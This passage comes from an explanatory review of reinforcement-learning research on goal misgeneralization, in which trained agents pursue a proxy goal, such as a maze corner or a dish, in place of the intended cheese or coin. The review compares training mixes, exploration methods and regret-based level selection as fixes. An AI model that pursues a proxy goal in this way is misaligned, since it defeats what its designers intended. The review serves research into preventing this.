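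Training has to include enough of the distinguishing levels while keeping the ordinary ones. When α was 1, the agents in Keys and Chests trained only in mazes with many keys and few chests. They did worse in the ordinary mazes, where keys are scarce, because those mazes were now unfamiliar.

### Why the thresholds differ

In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, but it was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might have worked. The figure therefore isn't a threshold that can be compared directly with the 10 per cent needed in two of these environments. Whether 2 per cent was enough also depends on what counts as working. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it as preventing goal misgeneralization, but if adamShimi read the graph correctly, about a third of the failures remained.

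Another reason may be how much the agent loses by pursuing the proxy, which is c in Theorem 1. A mouse that takes the dish ends the episode without getting the cheese, so it loses all the reward in that maze. A mouse that collects too many keys can still open chests, so unless time runs out, the delay is its only loss. The smaller the loss in each distinguishing maze, the more of these mazes training needs. This would explain the difference between Cheese on a Dish and Keys and Chests, but not the result for Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse that stays in the corner also loses everything.

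The 1 per cent threshold also depends on how many times the dish is marked in what the agent sees. Cheese on a Dish adapts a maze in which Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. In the 2025 version, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the experiments that gave the threshold, Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese in one grid but the dish in six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn from and the failure clearer. When they marked the dish in only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when α was small. Adding copies made the trained agent much more prone to pursuing the dish.

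The training settings also differed. Both groups used PPO, and the CoinRun, corner and dish agents all trained for 200 million steps, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower. Slower learning could leave the policy further from optimal after the same number of steps, and so raise the share of distinguishing situations needed, though neither group tested this. CoinRun agents also learn from pictures, while the agents in the 2025 mazes receive the positions of objects directly.

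adamShimi had suggested in 2021 that the share might depend on how much simpler the proxy is than the intended goal, with a smaller gap needing fewer corrective examples. Running right is about as simple as a goal can be, while getting to the corner of a maze requires finding a route. By this reasoning CoinRun should need more examples than the corner maze, but the results point the other way. With so many other differences between the experiments, this is only weak evidence against the idea.

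Longer training in the dish mazes corrected agents at α = 0.001 but not at much smaller shares, which is consistent with how many mazes they saw with the cheese and dish apart. At α = 0.01, an agent sees about 16,000 such mazes in 200 million steps. At α = 0.001, it needs 1.5 billion steps to see about 12,000. If only the number of such mazes mattered, an agent at α = 0.00001 would need about 200 billion steps, enough to see as many as an agent at the 1 per cent threshold. It would probably need more, because the ordinary mazes in between keep reinforcing the habit of going to the dish.

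### Proxies chosen by the experimenters

In all these experiments the researchers chose in advance which two goals would be confused. This let them control the share of distinguishing situations, but the results can't show how often an unplanned proxy would appear. Langosco and colleagues argue that proxies are common in complex environments, because any difficult goal has many subgoals that are easier to learn. Their experiments show what can happen when such a proxy exists.

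Some of the settings also had to be adjusted before the failure appeared clearly. Rohin Shah recalls that his group set out to show an agent that collected shields for too long, and had to change Monster Gridworld quite a bit to get that result. At one stage the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In the final version, each monster has a 20 per cent chance of moving twice in a turn. At another stage the agents wandered without planning their routes, possibly because the grid held so many objects that planning had little benefit.

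As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of tuning makes the examples poor evidence of how common the problem is. It matters less when comparing different shares of distinguishing situations within one environment. Both the 25-step and the 200-step agents faced the faster monsters, so the monsters' speed can't by itself explain why only the 25-step agents kept collecting shields. The thresholds of 1 and 10 per cent, however, are specific to particular mazes, networks and training runs, and a designer working on something else has no reason to expect the same numbers.

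The environments are also very small. Each ordinary training run in the corner or dish mazes took about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, which made it practical to test so many values of α. Much of the wider discussion still relies on a few examples of this kind. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates goal misgeneralization with the agent that ignored the moved coin. Newer work is more systematic. Brown and Young compared more than 100 ways of training an agent and tested each in over 250 new environments, but they also used simple mazes.

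Shah and colleagues propose an experiment that would depend less on the researchers' choice of proxy. Researchers would take an ordinary training environment and list the features that never change in it, such as the coin's position in CoinRun. They would then vary each feature at test time and count how many changes led to goal misgeneralization.

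## Experiments that vary how the agent explores

The experiments in CoinRun, the mazes and Monster Gridworld changed what an agent could encounter by moving objects or lengthening episodes. Other researchers have kept the levels the same and changed how the agent explores them. Better exploration often raises the agent's return in new levels, but these researchers rarely check which goal the agent pursues when it does badly.

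### A new start in a familiar grid

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) begins with a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and gets a reward of 2 for reaching the next corner along the same edge, four moves away. Each move that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −0.04. In the test, the goal stays in the same place, but the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite it, eight moves away.

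One experiment compared agents that sometimes acted at random with agents that added a bonus to the value of each action, with larger bonuses for actions they had tried less often. Both kinds quickly learned the best route in training. When they started from a new position, the bonus agents reliably took the best route, while the random explorers did worse on average and varied widely over 100 runs.

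Each agent kept its value estimates in a table, with a separate entry for every square and action. No neural network generalized from one square to similar ones, so the difference came from which squares and actions the agents had tried. An agent that has learned the route along the edge rarely strays far from it by accident, so it learns little about the opposite corner. This is a failure of capability, because the agent has poor estimates of what to do in that part of the grid and is not seeking a different destination.

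### Exploring where networks disagree

For larger games, Jiang and colleagues developed exploration via distributional ensembles (EDE). An agent that trains on many levels can be unsure of an action's value because it has little experience with the action, or because the action's return depends on the level and the screen doesn't show which level the agent is in. More exploration reduces only the uncertainty that comes from inexperience.

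EDE tells them apart with a network that has several output branches, each of which predicts a probability distribution over returns. Suppose two branches both predict that an action returns 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Their predictions agree, so the uncertainty lies in the game. If one branch instead predicts 0 every time and the other predicts 1 every time, their predictions disagree, and more data would show which is right. The overall variance of the predictions is 0.25 in both cases, but EDE's measure of inexperience is 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

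The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value plus a multiple of the square root of this uncertainty. Several copies of the agent collect data at once, each with a different multiple, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a route.

Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes CoinRun and the maze game. EDE's median score in new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, a version of DQN that also predicts the range of returns. Full EDE did better than agents with only the uncertainty bonus, which did better than agents with only the varied multiples. Two older methods that explore wherever overall uncertainty is high did worse than plain DQN.

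In Crafter, a game that calls for long-term planning, the Rainbow algorithm scored 11.7 per cent after a million steps when it explored with EDE, compared with 4.3 per cent with its original exploration method. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode and has no separate test worlds, so this result shows faster learning across many worlds. The Procgen result is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that exploration can raise test scores simply by improving training. Only the small grid experiment rules out this explanation, because both kinds of agent had mastered the grid in training.

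### ExpGen: exploring after training

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpGen, a method that makes the agent explore once it is in a new level. ExpGen trains ten policies to earn reward in the ordinary way and a separate policy that only explores. The exploration policy has a memory and earns more reward the more the current screen differs from the most similar screens earlier in the episode.

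In a new level, ExpGen takes an action if enough of the ten policies agree on it. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of the ten agree. The number of steps is random, so that the agent doesn't get stuck moving back and forth between two squares.

The method relies on the finding that exploring transfers to new levels better than reward-seeking does. Zisselman and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and measured how far each score fell in new ones:

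| Game | Fall in exploration score | Fall in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

They suggest that a network can memorize the best route through each training maze, but that covering a whole maze takes more varied behaviour, which is harder to memorize.

ExpGen solved 83 per cent of new mazes, compared with 56 per cent for PPO and 66 per cent for the best earlier method. In Heist, another maze game, its success rate was 74 per cent, compared with PPO's 24 per cent. Results in other games were mixed, with an average score about twice PPO's in BigFish but below PPO's in Plunder and Leaper.

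Zisselman and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of training a single policy on the task reward plus the exploration reward. They tested five weights for the exploration reward in the maze game, with several discount factors. The best combination, which gave the exploration reward a tenth of the total weight, did somewhat better than PPO in new mazes but worse than ExpGen.

The exploration policy also learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the bonuses. A mouse that gathered data this way could visit every other square of a maze without learning the reward for reaching the cheese. Its coverage of squares would be high, but the data would be missing the most important one.

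ExpGen would probably not help a mouse that had trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner. All ten policies would have learned from the same ambiguous data. If they all ran to the corner, they would agree, and the exploration policy would never take over. The ordinary Procgen mazes don't have this problem, because the goal can be anywhere in them. When PPO fails there, it is more likely to have failed to find the way than to have learned the wrong goal.

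### The coloured cross

In the small grid, better exploration helped because the agent could have visited the test squares in training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) examines whether exploration can also help in levels the agent can't reach in training. Weltevrede and colleagues use the example of an agent on a cross whose arms are two squares long. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a green square in the middle. It can also step directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next.

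Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. If the agent starts at the top of the blue cross, the shortest route is to move down twice, so "down" is the right action throughout. Each of the other three colours matches a different action. A network can therefore solve all four levels by learning one action per colour, without using the agent's position.

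This rule works in only 8 of the 32 combinations of colour and square that the agent can reach outside the middle. If the agent steps across to another arm of the blue cross, it has to move left, right or up instead. Over all 32 combinations, each colour goes equally often with each action, so colour doesn't predict the action.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained 100 PPO agents on these levels and tested them on white crosses. The agents solved the training levels but often failed on the white crosses. Once they had learned the short routes, they saw little else, so colour kept predicting the right action. This resembles policy confounding. Agents that began each episode with up to eight random moves learned more slowly, but did about as well on the training levels and much better on the white crosses.

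No action can turn a blue cross white, so these agents had never visited a test state either. The extra states helped because they included the same square in several colours with the same right answer. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, the standard technique of adding altered copies of training examples, such as recoloured pictures, so that a network learns to ignore the alteration.

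The green square is in the middle of every cross, just as the cheese is always in the corner, so exploration can't separate "reach the green square" from "reach the middle". An agent that has visited all 32 combinations could have learned either goal, and the white crosses would not show which.

### How Explore-Go works

Weltevrede and colleagues turned the idea of exploring at the start into a general method, Explore-Go. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random number k between 0 and a maximum K. For k steps, the agent follows a policy that ignores the task reward and only explores. An ordinary episode then starts wherever the agent has ended up, and the program trains the agent only on what happens from there.

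This makes the method suitable for PPO, because PPO still learns only from its current policy's experience, which now has more varied starting points. In the coloured cross, random moves are enough for the exploration phase. In larger environments, Weltevrede and colleagues usually train a separate exploration agent on the steps that the main agent doesn't use.

Their main test was Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms connected by narrow doorways. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 others, with the doorways and goal in new places. The agent can't move the doorways or the goal, so it can't reach the test levels from the training levels. In 20 runs of 8 million steps, Explore-Go improved the return in the test levels for both DQN and PPO. The exploration steps count towards the 8 million, so the agents did better despite learning from less data. The results depended little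 on whether K was 25, 50 or 100.

### When more coverage makes the values worse

Discarding the exploration steps looks wasteful, since they too come from unfamiliar states. But a value-based agent such as DQN needs more than a visit to a state. It also needs a target, a number that its estimate should move towards. For an action that leads from state s to state s′, the target is

reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in s′)

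If the agent has rarely acted well from s′, the estimate on the right may be wrong, and the error passes into the target for s.

With a discount factor of 0.9 on the coloured cross, the action that enters the middle is worth 1, so moving inwards from the end of an arm is worth 0.9. Stepping across to the end of another arm is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent should move inwards. Suppose an exploring agent steps across from the right arm to the bottom arm of the blue cross, where it has hardly ever been, and the network overestimates the value there as 1.1. The target for stepping across becomes 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which is more than 0.9, so the agent learns to step across.

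In the level that starts on the right arm, the agent knows from experience that it should move inwards from the same square. To fit both lessons, the network has to learn something like "move inwards here, unless the background is blue". The new data have broken the old link between colour and action, but the wrong target has created another false correlation, between the action and a combination of colour and position. (The overestimate is invented, but Weltevrede and colleagues give this general explanation.)

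Four Rooms is small enough that the true value of every reachable state can be calculated and compared with the network's estimate. The average difference is the value error. Adding a small number of random steps to DQN's replay buffer hardly changed the return in training and slightly raised the return in new levels, but it also raised the value error. The benefit of the extra states apparently slightly outweighed the harm from the wrong targets.

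Another experiment compared Explore-Go with two ways of making DQN explore more throughout training. One used EDE's technique of giving each data-collecting copy a different level of exploration. These agents tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agents did, but they had a higher value error and earned less in new levels. The other raised DQN's exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. This too increased coverage and made the replay buffer more varied, but it didn't make the values more accurate, and the agents did worse than those with Explore-Go.

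Explore-Go avoids much of the problem because, after exploring, the agent tries to reach the goal from the unfamiliar state. It takes the actions it currently thinks best and sees the results, which corrects its estimates. When Weltevrede and colleagues put the exploration steps back into the replay buffer, the value error rose and the return in new levels fell. Because the exploration method was the same, this is their most direct evidence that the steps themselves can do harm. They acknowledge that their experiments don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and value error.

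Measures such as concentrability reflect how often a state occurs in the data, but not whether the agent has learned a correct value for it. Two agents with the same coverage could therefore still differ in how well they choose between the cheese and the corner.

### Results outside the grids

One of the larger experiments, which has some bearing on goals, used a first-person maze from the game platform ViZDoom in which the agent had to find a green vest. The vest was always in one of four places during training, but could be in any of 14 during testing. Agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but the Explore-Go agents did significantly better in testing.

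An agent would do badly in this test if it had learned to visit the four familiar places rather than look for the vest, or if it was looking for the vest but got lost. The study reports only returns, so it doesn't show whether the unsuccessful agents headed for the old places.

The benefit was less clear with simulated robot arms and fingers. When the agents received the robot's position and movement as numbers, Explore-Go had at most a slight advantage. When they learned from images, it clearly helped in one of two tasks. Most of the tasks involve reaching a particular state, and Weltevrede and colleagues leave open how well the method works for other kinds of goal.

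An earlier version of the method did poorly on Procgen. In *Explore-Go* (2024), Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game and had an RND agent explore for up to 200 steps per episode. Explore-Go did not differ significantly from ordinary PPO in 11 of the 16 games, and it may have done slightly better in three and slightly worse in two.

The three games with possible gains have objects that move on their own, so even an agent that hardly moves reaches varied states. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore suspect that their exploration agent was not exploring very well. If so, the weak result is little evidence of whether more coverage would have helped. It would still show that an exploration phase doesn't guarantee coverage, so a designer has to measure which states the agent visited.

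### The nearest test of a learned goal

An agent's return in new levels can rise because it navigates better or because it pursues a different goal. None of the comparisons by Jiang, Zisselman, Weltevrede and their colleagues separates these two causes. To separate them, researchers would have to put the intended goal and a proxy in different places and record which one the agent goes to. No published study appears to do this while varying an exploration bonus.

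The closest experiment varies which stored data an agent learns from. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Gupta, Rudner and colleagues collected 6,000 episodes from mazes with the goal in the top right corner and 200 from mazes with the goal at a random spot. About 3 per cent of the episodes could therefore distinguish the goal from the corner. The agents learned only from these episodes and never explored.

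Some agents learned from steps sampled uniformly from the records. For others, the researchers trained several value networks at once and sampled steps more often if the networks' estimates of an action's value differed. This gives more weight to unfamiliar situations without anyone specifying the proxy.

In mazes with the goal at a random spot, agents that learned from disputed steps needed half as many training steps to match the best score of agents that learned from evenly drawn steps. Both kinds did equally well when the goal was in the corner. Gupta and colleagues also found that the agents trained on evenly drawn steps could still find their way to the top right corner of difficult mazes, so they were competent at navigating but went to the wrong place.

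With enough training, however, both kinds of agent reached similar final scores. Choosing the data well made learning faster, but there is little evidence here that it changed which goal the agents learned. It would still help an agent whose training stops early, which Gupta and colleagues point out could easily happen. Scores on the common mazes level off long before the agent has learned what to do in the rare ones, so a designer watching those scores would see no reason to continue training.

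The experiment supports the idea that uncertainty can point an agent to the data that distinguish two goals. But those data were already in the records, whereas an exploration method has to make the agent collect such data.

### The missing experiment

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a goal as training-compatible if it is consistent with what the trained agent does in the states visited during training. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible. Wider exploration adds states, and so adds conditions a goal has to meet. The question is whether exploration bonuses add the states that rule out a proxy such as reaching the end of the level, and whether training then changes the agent's behaviour to match.

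The mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used would be a good place to start. Researchers could misplace the cheese in 1 per cent of them, too few for ordinary training, and train separate groups of agents without a bonus, with novelty bonuses of several strengths, and with Explore-Go. Each agent would meet roughly 16,000 mazes with misplaced cheese. If a corner-seeking mouse came across the cheese in a tenth of them, it would have 1,600 examples of the better route. A bonus that raised this to a half would give it 8,000. (Both shares are invented, and the experiment would need to record the real ones.)

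The bonus must fade to zero well before the end of training, so that all the agents finish on the same reward. Some groups should also train with the cheese in the corner of every maze. Their data can't distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, so any change in the learned goal would have to come from something else, such as a change in what is easy for the network to learn.

Afterwards, every agent would face the same new mazes, with the cheese far from the corner. If the agents that explored more reached the cheese more often and stopped at the corner less often, exploration would have changed the goal. If they reached both less often, they would have become less capable. The researchers would also need a baseline for how often agents reach the cheese by accident, like the invisible coin that Langosco and colleagues used.

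Another version would make exploration the only source of situations that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. Suppose every maze starts with the cheese in the corner, but the mouse can push the cheese as well as eat it. Ordinary training gives the mouse no reason to push it, but with Explore-Go the mouse would sometimes have moved the cheese before the ordinary part of the episode began, and running to the corner would then earn nothing. The exploration method would determine how often this happened, and the researchers could compare that frequency with the goal each agent learned. With purely random exploration, it might stay close to zero, because the mouse would first have to cross the maze to reach the cheese.

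## Experiments that search for situations where the agent fails

An exploring agent may never reach the situations that distinguish two goals. Designers can instead search for the levels where the current policy loses the most return, and train the agent on those. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner of a maze loses no return when the cheese is there, but loses almost all of it in many mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A search for large losses should therefore keep finding such mazes, even if nobody has thought of the corner as a possible goal. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese, those losses shrink and the search moves on to other weaknesses.

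The search has to measure losses by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, rather than by low return alone. If walls block every route to the cheese, every policy earns nothing, so the return is as low as possible but the regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting the levels with the lowest return in their corner mazes. For most training mixes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the selected mazes, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

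### Minimax expected regret

Researchers call the part of the program that selects levels the adversary. In the ideal version, the adversary looks at a policy π and chooses the mix of levels Λ in which π has the highest average regret, G(π, Λ). Training then looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

minimize over π: max G(π, Λ), where the maximum is over all mixes Λ

This objective is minimax expected regret. Since the adversary can put all its weight on a single level, the objective is equivalent to minimizing the policy's regret on the level where that regret is highest.

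Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that if a policy is within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, then

V(π, deploy) ≥ max V(deploy) − ε

for every deployment mix drawn from the same set of levels. The proof is short. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them and has no regret anywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every level. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε, whatever the weights.

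Neither α nor β appears in the result. Under Theorem 1, a policy could concentrate its losses in rare levels because the tolerance applied to an average over training. Here the tolerance applies to each level separately. With ε = 0.02, a mouse that loses 0.98 in a single maze fails the test, whether that maze makes up a hundredth or a millionth of the training mix.

Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix is within ε of minimax regret. A designer who wants this guarantee therefore needs a policy within ε of minimax regret, although other training methods might also find one.

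A real adversary won't always find the worst mix. If the regret of the mix it finds is always within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. If the adversary misses misplaced cheese altogether, η is close to 1 and the guarantee is of little use.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and a mouse that opens the wrong one gets nothing. Even the best policy then has a regret of about 0.5 in the worse case. An adversary that looks for the highest regret may keep choosing these mazes, where the mouse can't improve, and never choose a maze where it has an avoidable regret of 0.4. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can stagnate in this way. They proposed a stricter objective that keeps the worst-case bound but also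 requires good behaviour in the remaining levels. Their algorithm kept learning where the standard approach had stopped. The problem doesn't arise in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, because the mouse sees the whole grid.

### Replaying the levels with the highest regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced training on high-regret levels with a method called PAIRED, in which one neural network learns to build levels for another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that start from randomly generated levels. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), keeps a store of up to 4,096 levels and repeats the following steps:

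1. The program chooses at random between trying new levels and replaying stored ones. On average it tries two new batches for each batch it replays.
2. If it tries new levels, it draws them from the training mix, runs the current policy in them and estimates the regret in each. It stores those with the highest estimates, and the policy stays as it was.
3. If it replays, it picks a batch from the store, runs the policy, updates the policy with PPO and re-estimates the regret.

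The chance of replaying a given level is

(1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

as *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) set out. P_S is higher for levels with a higher score, which here is the estimated regret, and P_C is higher for levels the program hasn't replayed recently. The second term, with ρ = 0.1 in these experiments, matters because an estimate becomes outdated as the policy changes.

The robust method doesn't train the agent on new levels, only on replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent also trained on random levels can sacrifice return in its worst levels to do better in typical ones. The paper models training as a game between the agent and an adversary, and studies its equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. If a share p of the training comes from replay and returns lie between 0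 and 1, worst-case regret at the equilibrium can be up to 2(1 − p) above the minimum. This excess is at most 0.2 when p = 0.9, and zero when the agent learns only from replayed levels. The result assumes perfect regret scores and doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. In practice, agents that skipped the updates on new levels did better on mazes and racing tracks designed by people, even though they learned from less data.

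*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced the second method, ACCEL, which adds a step after each replay. The program copies the replayed levels, makes small random changes to the copies, estimates their regret and stores those with the highest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 changes to each copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting square. In their main experiments on the corner mazes, the changes never moved the cheese, so ordinary mazes could not produce mazes with misplaced cheese, but a single maze with misplaced cheese could produce many more.

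This matters most when distinguishing levels are very rare. In a run of normal length, ACCEL would draw about 1.6 million new mazes, as many as ordinary training does. At α = 0.00001, only about 16 of them would have misplaced cheese. Ordinary training uses each such maze once, in one batch, whereas ACCEL can store it, replay it and create variants of it. ACCEL needs extra play to estimate regret, which doubled the running time in these mazes to about 80 minutes.

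### Estimating regret

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return in a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates. One subtracts the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. The other replaces that highest return with the true optimum, which a separate solver calculates. In the cheese mazes, the solver finds the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Nobody could write such a solver for most real tasks, so here it stands in for a better estimator than designers currently have.

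The first estimate can miss failures caused by proxy goals. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its best return and its current return there are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret may be 0.98. The search therefore still depends on exploration, because the mouse has to reach the cheese at least once, perhaps by accident, before the estimate can include what it loses by running to the corner.

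### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

With one exception, both methods replayed distinguishing levels more often than they appeared in the training mix, whichever estimate they used. In most cases this was enough to change the learned goal. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels had misplaced cheese, and some succeeded with less, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. ACCEL with the exact solver did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with the best-return estimate was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

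In the dish mazes, most regret-based methods did better at small shares after 200 million steps than ordinary training did after 1.5 billion, so their advantage wasn't only faster learning. Unlike ordinary training, they also held up when the researchers marked the dish in more of the grids that the agent sees. The share of distinguishing levels that the adversary selected hardly changed, so the extra markings apparently didn't make the regret harder to detect.

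However, the theorem's independence from α did not fully hold in practice. As distinguishing levels became rarer in the mix, they also became rarer in the store, and most methods eventually failed. Some agents also kept failing when the cheese was in particular positions. An agent close to minimax regret could not have such failures, so these agents had not reached the objective that Theorem 2 describes.

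The hardest case is α = 0, when the generator never produces a distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested four versions of ACCEL that differ in what the edits can do:

| Edits in the corner mazes | Result |
|---|---|
| Never move the cheese (main version) | Can multiply misplaced cheese but not create it |
| Always reposition the cheese, placing it at random with probability α and otherwise in the corner | Worse than the main version |
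| Reposition the cheese in this way in about 65% of copies | Between the two versions above |
| Always move the cheese to a random square | Works even at α = 0 |

The second version can create mazes with misplaced cheese, but its edit usually puts the cheese back in the corner, so most copies of a useful maze are no longer useful. The fourth version succeeded at α = 0 with either regret estimate, but it did so because someone had written an edit that moves the cheese, which gave the program a second generator of levels.

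### Why the search failed in Keys and Chests

The exception was Keys and Chests with the best-return estimate, where the adversary didn't raise the share of distinguishing levels and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. The agent can open at most three chests in any of these mazes. The distinguishing levels are the key-rich mazes, which contain only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to open them all by luck.

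Suppose that in a key-rich maze the agent has never opened more than one chest and currently opens one. Leaving out discounting, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 2. In a chest-rich maze it may once have opened all three and now open 2.5 on average, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary then stores the chest-rich maze and discards the one that would have corrected the agent. (These returns are invented.)

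ACCEL's copying then does harm by filling the store with variants of the wrong mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL suffered more than robust PLR. With the exact solver, the agent trained with ACCEL pursued the intended goal in the same game with the same edits. Only the regret estimate differed, so it very likely caused the failure.

### Better estimates, and a different selection rule

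Regret estimates also cause trouble outside the study of proxy goals. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common ones in a simulated robot-navigation task. Positive value loss averages how much better things went than the agent expected, ignoring the times they went worse. MaxMC subtracts the agent's predictions of its return from the best return so far. The researchers collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, and positive value loss gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. The likely cause is that the agent, which sees only part of its surroundings, predicts its return badly. Training worked well when the researchers selected solvable levels by the agent's actual failure rate, so the problem seems to be the estimates rather than regret as a goal.

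Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by learnability instead:

p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their program tries thousands of random levels, stores the most learnable ones and trains on a mixture of stored and new levels. In four environments, this produced agents that did better in their worst levels than agents trained with PLR or random levels. Researchers have since used learnability to choose training questions for language models, as in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025). *AceGRPO* (2026), which applies a related score to agents that write machine-learning code, warns that sampling strictly by the score can make training collapse onto a few tasks with highly variable results.

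Learnability differs from regret in the cases that matter most for proxy goals, where the agent usually fails. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that finds misplaced cheese in one attempt out of ten has a regret of 0.9 but a learnability of only 0.09, the same as if it succeeded nine times out of ten. If it always runs to the corner, learnability is zero and the rule gives the maze no priority. The rule could still help earlier in training, while the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by chance. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

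Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested the estimates in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the only route. As with misplaced cheese, a small subset of levels requires different behaviour. PLR with either of the common estimates did extremely poorly in test mazes that required the key, and selection by learnability also did poorly.

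Their new estimate, maximized negative advantage, compares the highest reward the agent predicted along its route with what it went on to get. The score is high when the agent gets much less than it predicted. A corner-seeking mouse might well score high, because it expects a reward near the corner and finds nothing. PLR did much better in the key mazes with this estimate. But the agent's predictions can also be too optimistic in mazes that have no solution, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

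With that correction, the new estimate gives a score of zero to a maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese, just as the best-return estimate and learnability do. PAIRED can avoid this by taking the best return from a second agent, but only if the second agent hasn't also learned to run to the corner. FARR trains a new policy for each level it scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation, so more accurate estimates leave time for fewer levels. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, instead of estimating regret.

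No published study has tested any of these newer methods where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behavior. A natural test would repeat the Keys and Chests experiment with each estimate. Adding an exploration bonus while the program scores new levels would also be worth trying, since a single lucky success is enough to reveal a large regret.

### When the reward or the generator is wrong

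Searching for high-regret levels gives rare levels more influence on training, including any where the reward is wrong. Suppose a bug in one maze in 10,000 rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese. The bug would have little effect on ordinary training. But under the faulty reward, a mouse that correctly fetches the cheese has high regret in that maze, so the adversary may store the maze, copy it and train the mouse to go to the dish. Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a good return only under the reward used in training.

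The search can, though, make such errors easier to find. A designer can't inspect 1.6 million mazes, but could check whether the reward is right in a sample of the 4,096 in the store. This helps less when even a careful reviewer can't tell whether the agent did what the designers wanted.

The other objection is that the search can only select levels that the generator or the edits can produce. If the cheese is in the corner of every available maze, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, so it satisfies the minimax objective perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reply that designers can often train agents in a very wide range of situations, using simulators or world models, which are neural networks that learn to imitate an environment. For cases where every available level is non-distinguishing, they point to other approaches, such as agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar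 situations.

If the range of possible levels is wide, random generation may almost never produce the ones that matter. When Mead and colleagues enlarged their key mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, the methods that rely on random levels fell well behind one that learns to build each maze as the agent explores it, though that method took about four times as long to train. They suggest that a world model guided by regret could eventually build more realistic environments in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more capable, they should become better at finding an agent's failures, so the method could improve as goal misgeneralization becomes more dangerous. But a system that invents its own training situations will also invent some that the designers never considered when they wrote the reward.

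## What decides the goal when the training data do not

A search for high-regret levels can't help if no available level separates the candidate goals. Training still produces an agent that pursues one of them, so something other than the data must determine which. Langosco and colleagues argue that, because proxies are so common in complex tasks, whether goal misgeneralization happens depends mostly on inductive bias. On this view, wider coverage reduces the number of goals that fit the data, but the network, the training algorithm and the agent's earlier training determine which of the remaining goals the agent learns.

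### A yellow gem or a red line

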